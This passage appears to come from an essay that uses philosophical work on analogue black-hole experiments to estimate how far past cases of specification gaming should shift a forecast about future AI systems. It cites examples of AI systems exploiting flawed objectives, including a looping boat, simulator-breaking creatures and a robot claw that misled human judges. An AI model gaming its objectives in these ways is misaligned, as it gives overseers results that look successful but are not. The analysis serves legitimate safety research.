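Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman question the need for an objective in the first place. They argue, in the 2011 paper *Abandoning Objectives* and later in a book, that the steps towards an ambitious discovery often don't resemble the discovery itself. A search that keeps only what looks closer to the goal may throw those steps away. Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones:

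$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{distance}(x,\,n_i)$$

Here n₁ to nₖ are the k previous behaviours most similar to x. Stanley and Lehman developed this mainly as a better way to make discoveries, but it also removes one incentive to game. A boat that circled in a lagoon would score well the first time and poorly after the search had produced the loop a few times.

But novelty is still a score, and the designers have to decide which differences count. Suppose they measure a simulated creature's behaviour by where it ends up. Most creatures finish within 10 metres of the start, but one exploits a bug that throws it 500 metres. It gets by far the highest novelty score, although the designers didn't want a creature that breaks the simulator. Dharna and colleagues trace many surprising exploits to the single-minded pursuit of an objective. Novelty search avoids this, but it doesn't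 ensure useful or safe results.

Someone also has to choose which discoveries to use. If that person picks the highest scorers on some test, the process has an objective again, and a large and varied collection gives the test many chances to be wrong. Choosing by eye avoids a written score, but human judges can be mistaken too, as they were about OpenAI's robot claw.

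## How far the record should move a forecast about a system nobody has built

The known cases of gaming come from systems that researchers could run and inspect, but the forecast is about a successor that nobody can test yet. Physicists have a similar problem with black holes. They can't experiment on one, but they can experiment on fluids that seem to follow the same equations. Some philosophers argue that this provides *analogue confirmation*, in which experiments on one system support a claim about an inaccessible one because the same law probably governs both. Their work includes a formula for how much such evidence can support a claim at most, and the formula also applies to gaming.

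### Black holes in the laboratory

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off a faint, heat-like glow, which physicists call Hawking radiation. The glow would be far weaker than the microwave background that fills space, so telescopes will probably never detect it. The calculation is also weak because it traces the radiation back to waves so short that the theories Hawking used probably fail at that scale.

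In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed using a fluid that flows faster than sound as a substitute for a black hole. Sound waves can't travel upstream in such a fluid, much as light can't escape from a black hole. The equations for sound in the fluid have the same form as Hawking's and predict similar radiation, made of sound instead of light. They also have a similar weakness, because they treat the fluid as continuous and fail at the scale of atoms. But experimenters can check whether this failure affects the prediction. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of extremely cold atoms, and other groups have reported related effects in water tanks.

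In Nautilus' *Philosophers Debate New Sonic Black Hole Discovery*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg says that if the simplifying assumptions don't mislead physicists about sound, that is a good reason to believe they don't mislead them about black holes either. The forecast about AI relies on the same kind of inference, with existing paradigms in place of the fluids and a future one in place of the black hole.

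*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) represents the inference as a network of four claims, each of which has a counterpart in the argument about gaming.

| Claim | In physics | In the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| X | Unknown physics at tiny scales doesn't affect the radiation | The universality hypothesis is true |
| A | The standard model of the fluid is correct | An existing paradigm is prone to gaming |
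| E | Experimenters observe the radiation in the fluid | Someone publishes a case from that paradigm |
| M | Hawking's model is correct for real black holes | The successor would game often enough for its designers to need to plan for it |

If X is true, A and M both become more likely, and A makes E more likely. Observing E therefore raises the probability of A, then of X, and finally of M. E affects the probability of M only through A and X. Without some reason to believe X, an experiment on a fluid would not be evidence about black holes, however closely the equations matched.

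Selective reporting weakens the step from E to A, because it makes a published case poor evidence that the paradigm is prone to gaming.

### A ceiling on the forecast

Dardashti and colleagues then ask what happens when several different fluids all show the effect. Let γ be the likelihood ratios of all the sources multiplied together, and let ¬X mean that X is false. The probability of M rises by

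$$\frac{P(X)\,P(\neg X)\,(\gamma-1)}{P(X)\,\gamma+P(\neg X)}\,\bigl[P(M\mid X)-P(M\mid\neg X)\bigr]$$

Each new source makes γ larger, but the rise levels off. However many sources agree, it can't exceed

$$P(\neg X)\,\bigl[P(M\mid X)-P(M\mid\neg X)\bigr]$$

Evidence from other systems can at most make X certain. M then has probability P(M | X), and only evidence about the target can raise it further. Dardashti and colleagues call this *saturation*. In their illustration, each source has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, and three or four successful experiments bring the rise in M's probability close to its limit if X starts above 50 percent. If X starts at exactly 50 percent, three sources provide 75 percent of the possible rise and four provide 86 percent.

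Suppose someone who has never heard of the recorded cases thinks the universality hypothesis is as likely to be true as false. They give the successor a 90 percent chance of gaming often if the hypothesis is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false, so their forecast starts at 65 percent. Even if the record convinced them that the hypothesis is true, their forecast would rise only to 90 percent, an increase of 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4), or 25 percentage points.

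How far the record should move the forecast depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each paradigm has a 95 percent chance of producing a published case of specification gaming if the universality hypothesis is true and a 50 percent chance if it is false. A published case from any one paradigm then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favor of the hypothesis.

| How to count the record | Combined likelihood ratio | Universality hypothesis | Successor games often |
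|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1 | 50% | 65% |
| Three independent paradigms | 6.86 | 87% | 84% |
| Three paradigms worth 1.5 | 2.62 | 72% | 76% |
| Three paradigms, reported selectively | 1.18 | 54% | 67% |
| Unlimited independent paradigms | Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

The third row discounts for overlap by raising 1.9 to the effective number of cases, 1.5, instead of 3. This is only a rough adjustment, because a real count of paradigms can't be fractional. The fourth row assumes that people are so keen to publish examples of gaming that a paradigm would produce a known case 90 percent of the time even if the universality hypothesis were false. The likelihood ratio for each paradigm then falls to 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. With both discounts, the forecast ends at 66 percent, one percentage point above where it started.

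The fourth row seems closest to the truth for the anecdotes alone, though measured rates could justify a higher likelihood ratio. The forecast depends heavily on how many sources count as independent. Treating each of the 60 or so cases on Krakovna's list as an independent source with a ratio of 1.9 would put the forecast at its 90 percent ceiling.

A paradigm that clearly didn't game its objectives would move the forecast more than any of the three that did. On the original figures, that result has a 5 percent probability if the universality hypothesis is true and a 50 percent probability if it is false. It would lower the forecast from 84 percent to 60 percent. Qiu and colleagues' experiments with evolution strategies point in this direction but are far too narrow to count as a result for a whole paradigm.

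The calculation also assumes that the cases are new to the forecaster. Dardashti and colleagues discuss a long-standing objection that arguments from analogy rely on information people already have, which can't raise their probabilities again. They reply that experiments on fluids produce new evidence. But most people who forecast AI already know about the boat and the falling creatures. Someone who settled on 65 percent with these cases in mind has already counted them and should not move to 84.

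### When an expected result is weak evidence

Dardashti and colleagues also conclude that physicists will learn more about black holes from materials they understand less well. Physicists are fairly sure how a Bose–Einstein condensate behaves, so they would learn little from a successful prediction about one. They are less sure about the physics of superfluid helium-3, so they would learn more from a success there. Dardashti and colleagues' proof assumes that X is more likely true than false.

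Similarly, a case of gaming barely moves the forecast if it would be almost as likely when the universality hypothesis is false as when it is true. Suppose a new paradigm closely resembles reinforcement learning, so that the chance of finding a case is 99 percent if the hypothesis is true and 95 percent if it is false. Finding one raises the forecast from 65 percent to about 66. For a less familiar paradigm, the chances might be 60 and 20 percent, and finding a case would raise the forecast from 65 percent to about 78.

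This is not a general rule. If the 60 percent became 95 while the 20 percent stayed the same, people would expect a case more strongly, yet finding one would raise the forecast further, to 81 percent. The proof changes several probabilities together, and the result can reverse if only one of them changes. How far a finding moves the forecast depends on how strongly believers and sceptics disagree about the outcome, and unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to that disagreement.

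Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, reject the advice to prefer poorly understood materials for such simulations. Their example is a simulated black hole made from electrons on a one-dimensional lattice. The physicists needed a good theory of the lattice to argue that the particles they counted were thermal radiation at all. Researchers have the same trouble with language models, where an apparent exploit may be imitation or lack of skill. The best test would use an optimizer that researchers understand well enough to diagnose, on a task where they disagree about whether it will game the objective.

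### Causes that would carry over to the successor

So far, the calculation has used a single 40 percent chance that the successor would game its objective if the universality hypothesis is false. But that chance depends on which rival explanation is right. If designers' habits cause gaming, it would carry over if people with the same habits wrote the successor's objective. If the cause is a fault specific to neural networks, it would disappear in a successor that doesn't use them. If selective reporting accounts for most of the record, gaming is uncommon and there is little to carry over.

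Suppose the 50 percent for "not X" consists of 20 percent for designers' habits, 15 for neural networks and 15 for selective reporting. The chance that the successor often games its objectives might be 70 percent under designers' habits and 20 percent under each of the other two explanations, which gives a weighted average of 40 percent, as before. Suppose also that each of the three paradigms has a 95 percent chance of producing a known case under universality or designers' habits, and a 90 percent chance under selective reporting. If neural networks were the cause, the chance would be 95 percent for reinforcement-learning agents and language models but 2 percent for evolutionary search. These figures are also illustrative.

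| Main explanation | Before the record | After the record | Chance that the successor games often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality hypothesis | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Designers' habits | 20% | 24% | 70% |
| Features of neural networks | 15% | Under 1% | 20% |
| Selective reporting | 15% | 15% | 20% |

The forecast rises from 65 to 74 percent, but part of that increase doesn't depend on the universality hypothesis. The evolutionary cases nearly eliminate the neural-network explanation, which was one of the more reassuring ones. That makes designers' habits more likely to be the explanation if the universality hypothesis is false, and raises the chance of gaming in that case from 40 to 50 percent. In Dardashti and colleagues' network that figure can't change, because evidence affects the probability of gaming (M) only by changing the probability of the universality hypothesis (X).

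Splitting the alternatives also lowers the limit that the forecast approaches as researchers add paradigms, from 90 percent to 84. More cases of the same kind can't raise that limit because they can't separate the universality hypothesis from designers' habits. To go higher, researchers would need cases in which the usual habits played no part, such as the checkerboards in structural engineering.

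Biologists make a similar inference when they test a drug on mice. Nappo and Cangiotti point out that extending results from a laboratory animal to other species is justified mainly by the assumption of common ancestry. That shared ancestry makes mice useful to a doctor who wants to know about humans, but it is a problem for a biologist looking for a law that holds for all life, because it makes mice and humans count as less than two independent cases. Whether overlap among gaming cases is a weakness likewise depends on whether the aim is to establish a law or to predict a system that will probably come from the same community.

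The 70 percent for designers' habits is therefore an estimate of how much the successor's designers will have in common with today's. Some habits have been very persistent, such as rewarding progress without penalizing its loss. AI systems rather than people might write the successor's objectives, but they would have learned to do so largely from human examples. However, designers could improve quickly if gaming became expensive. If the figure for designers' habits were 20 percent instead of 70, the forecast would start at 55 percent and rise only to 62.

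The neural-network explanation could also apply in part to future systems, because some proposed successors still use neural networks for part of the work and would keep whatever faults those networks have. For these designs, 20 percent may be too low, but raising it would hardly matter because the evolutionary cases make that explanation so improbable.

The two explanations that would also apply to a future paradigm call for different precautions. If designers' habits cause the gaming, better training for designers and independent review of objectives could remove much of the problem before anyone builds the new system. If the universality hypothesis is true, a strong enough search will find whatever flaws the reviewers miss, so designers would also need to limit the search or what the system can do.

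### Whether the argument is circular

*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2019) argues that analogue confirmation begs the question. Experiments on fluids can support the claim that anything Hawking's model describes correctly will radiate, but they can't show that the model describes black holes correctly, which is what physicists want to know. In the network, the arrow from X to M already assumes that black holes probably belong to the same class as the fluids.

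They use consciousness to illustrate the problem. A functionalist, who thinks that anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, might give functionalism a probability of 75 percent. A dualist, who thinks the mind is more than such organisation, might give it 1 percent. Suppose both observe thousands of conscious humans and treat each one as support for functionalism. Both would become more confident that a very different system with the right organisation, such as the population of China as a whole, is conscious. The dualist could fairly complain that observing more humans doesn't address whether the right organisation is enough for consciousness.

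The objection is partly right about gaming. The record can support the claim that strong optimizers of imperfect proxies game their objectives, but it can't show that a future system will be such an optimizer. That depends on whether its design meets the conditions for gaming, such as an optimized objective and enough search to find an exploit. A forecaster who only counts past paradigms is assuming that the new one will meet these conditions.

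Nappo and Cangiotti think that if the objection is meant to rule out all support, it would also rule out good inferences. In 1610 Galileo noticed that the line between the bright and dark parts of the Moon was wavy, like the edge of the shadows in a valley at sunrise, and inferred that the Moon had mountains. He had to assume that light behaved there as it does on Earth, which nobody had confirmed. His argument was circular by Crowther and colleagues' standard, yet the wavy line was surely some evidence of mountains.

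Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, give a more detailed example. Light in a star's core travels only about a centimetre before it interacts with matter, so astronomers can't see the nuclear reactions there. They still built a well-supported account of these reactions from laboratory measurements, the mixture of elements in space and the lifetimes of stars. Neutrinos, particles that escape from the core, later confirmed this account. The first neutrino counts disagreed with the theory, and matched it only after physicists worked out that neutrinos change type on the way to Earth.

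Evans and Thébault call the general method *inductive triangulation*, which means supporting one kind of inference with a different kind. For example, an astronomer can defend the assumption that distant matter resembles local matter by pointing out that distant things have usually turned out to resemble local ones when someone managed to observe them. This wouldn't convince someone who rejects all inference from experience, but few forecasters do.

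We can run a modest version of the same test on the history of specification gaming. Someone who knew only the evolutionary cases of the 1990s could have predicted that later game-playing agents would exploit their rewards, and someone who knew about both could have predicted the same of language models. Both predictions would have been correct, and each extended the pattern to a kind of system that didn't yet exist. Two correct predictions are not many, especially since the fields share people and methods, but they do test the step that Crowther and colleagues object to.

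A future AI paradigm is also easier to study than a black hole, because researchers can test small versions of the leading designs even though they can't test the finished system. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve already provide some evidence of this kind about hybrid designs.

### How much anyone needs to know about the successor

*Putting theory in its place* (Field 2021) takes a middle position, arguing that a universality argument is relevant to a system only if we know enough about the system's microscopic structure or can test its large-scale behaviour. Neither condition holds for black holes in the respects that matter for Hawking radiation. For an AI system, the structure would be how it sets objectives and searches for solutions, and the behaviour would be what its prototypes do on flawed tasks.

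Forecasters can partly meet these requirements for a particular proposal, such as a planner with hand-written costs. They can't meet either requirement for "whatever replaces deep learning", so they have to allow for designs that escape the problem. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the successor doesn't meet one of the conditions for gaming, and that it would then have a 20 percent chance of gaming often, whether or not the universality hypothesis is true. If the earlier figures hold for the remaining 70 percent, the forecast starts at about 52 percent, rises to 65 percent with evidence from three independent paradigms, and cannot exceed 69 percent. Uncertainty about the design therefore lowers the forecast by 19 points, as much as the entire record of gaming added in the first table.

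Nappo and Cangiotti's account suggests a way to reduce this uncertainty. They treat the fluids as *material analogies*, the philosopher Mary Hesse's term for similarities that people can recognise before they draw the inference. The similarities must also be relevant to the predicted effect, with no known difference that would undermine the prediction. On this view, the strength of the evidence depends on whether each fluid resembles a black hole in the relevant respects, and the variety of fluids has little value in itself.

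For gaming, this would mean comparing the successor with the most similar recorded systems instead of counting paradigms. If the successor is a large-scale evolutionary search with a fixed fitness function, Sims's creatures and the evolved radio are similar cases, and language models add little evidence. If every output has to pass an exact proof checker, the successor differs critically from nearly every recorded case, so the record is a poor guide however varied it is.

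Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, found a related problem in Dardashti and colleagues' model. In some circumstances, believing that the source and the target are *more* similar makes evidence from the source confirm less about the target. They developed another model in which greater similarity always increases confirmation, and they argue that the two models represent different kinds of inference. The original suits a forecaster who mainly doubts whether a general law exists, while the alternative is better for comparing the successor with a particular related system.

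### How much depends on the starting figures

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2026) raises a different objection, that the result depends heavily on starting probabilities that nobody has good reason to trust. The forecast about gaming has the same weakness. The next table changes the other inputs but keeps the three independent paradigms with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 each.

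| Universality hypothesis at the start | Chance of gaming if true | Chance of gaming if false | Forecast at the start | After three paradigms | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 84% | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% | 72% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

The same record raises the forecast by as little as 4 points or as much as 22. In this model, the record can correct only the first column, the probability of the universality hypothesis. The second and third columns are judgements about the successor, which cases from other systems can't improve.

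Linnemann and Wüthrich compare analogue confirmation with the study of gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. Astronomers at first analysed each collision separately, using starting probabilities meant to express ignorance. They published checks of how much the results depended on these probabilities, and treated strong dependence as a reason to collect more data. Once they had a catalogue of collisions, they used it to set better starting probabilities. For the event GW170729, this lowered an estimate of mass from 45 to 38 times the Sun's.

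Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude from this practice that a rise in probability is necessary for confirmation but not sufficient. If the result is sensitive to the starting figures, scientists also need confidence in those figures. By that standard, the record of gaming doesn't confirm that a successor will game its objectives, and nobody should present the 84 percent as a finding.

Someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for gaming still has to act on some probability, even if the evidence is poor. A sensible forecaster would show how the answer changes with the inputs, as the astronomers did at first. A catalogue could also help, because comparable gaming rates from many different optimizers would let forecasters base the starting figures on data instead of intuition.

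### What strong theory leaves for the record to add

Linnemann and Wüthrich argue that using better theory to solve this problem creates another one. Nobody should trust the result if the starting probabilities rest on speculative theory, whereas if a well-established theory already implies Hawking radiation, physicists can rely on that theory and the experiments on fluids add nothing. Linnemann and Wüthrich think Field's conditions raise the same difficulty, since anyone who knows enough about black holes to satisfy them no longer needs the experiments.

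The formula gives the same result for gaming. If theory alone raised the probability of the universality hypothesis to 95 percent, the forecast would start at 87.5 percent, and the record could add at most 2.5 points, bringing it to the 90 percent ceiling. People who find the theory of gaming convincing should therefore update their forecasts less on the recorded cases than people who don't, even though both groups often cite the theory and the cases together.

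Existing theorems generally don't yet prove that a particular search will exploit a proxy's flaws. Nappo and Cangiotti make a similar complaint about Hawking radiation, where the best-known universality result holds only under conditions nobody has verified for black holes.

Physicists have universality arguments that work much better. Near certain phase transitions, metals and fluids with very different compositions follow the same mathematical laws. A theory associated with Kenneth Wilson explains why their microscopic differences stop mattering. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) compares this theory with three families of arguments about black holes. The paper distinguishes *robustness*, in which an effect survives changes of detail within one type of system, from *universality*, in which it appears across different types. Wilson's approach,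 unlike the black-hole arguments, accounts for both in an integrated way.

The theory of gaming resembles the black-hole arguments more than it resembles Wilson's theory. It can often leave out the differences between optimizers, but only by assuming that each one reaches a high enough score. A theory like Wilson's would start from how different searches work and derive which differences stop mattering as the searches become stronger. For example, it would have to explain why GRPO found meaningless strings that evolution strategies avoided, and predict whether that difference would last with more computing power.

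Until a theory predicts when searches will find exploits, the record is useful as evidence that they can. Sims's creatures, the boat and the evolved radio show that real searches, some of them quite weak, reach exploits that their designers didn't foresee. A theorem proving that flaws exist could not have established this. The cases are less useful for showing that proxies have flaws, which theory and ordinary experience already make very likely.
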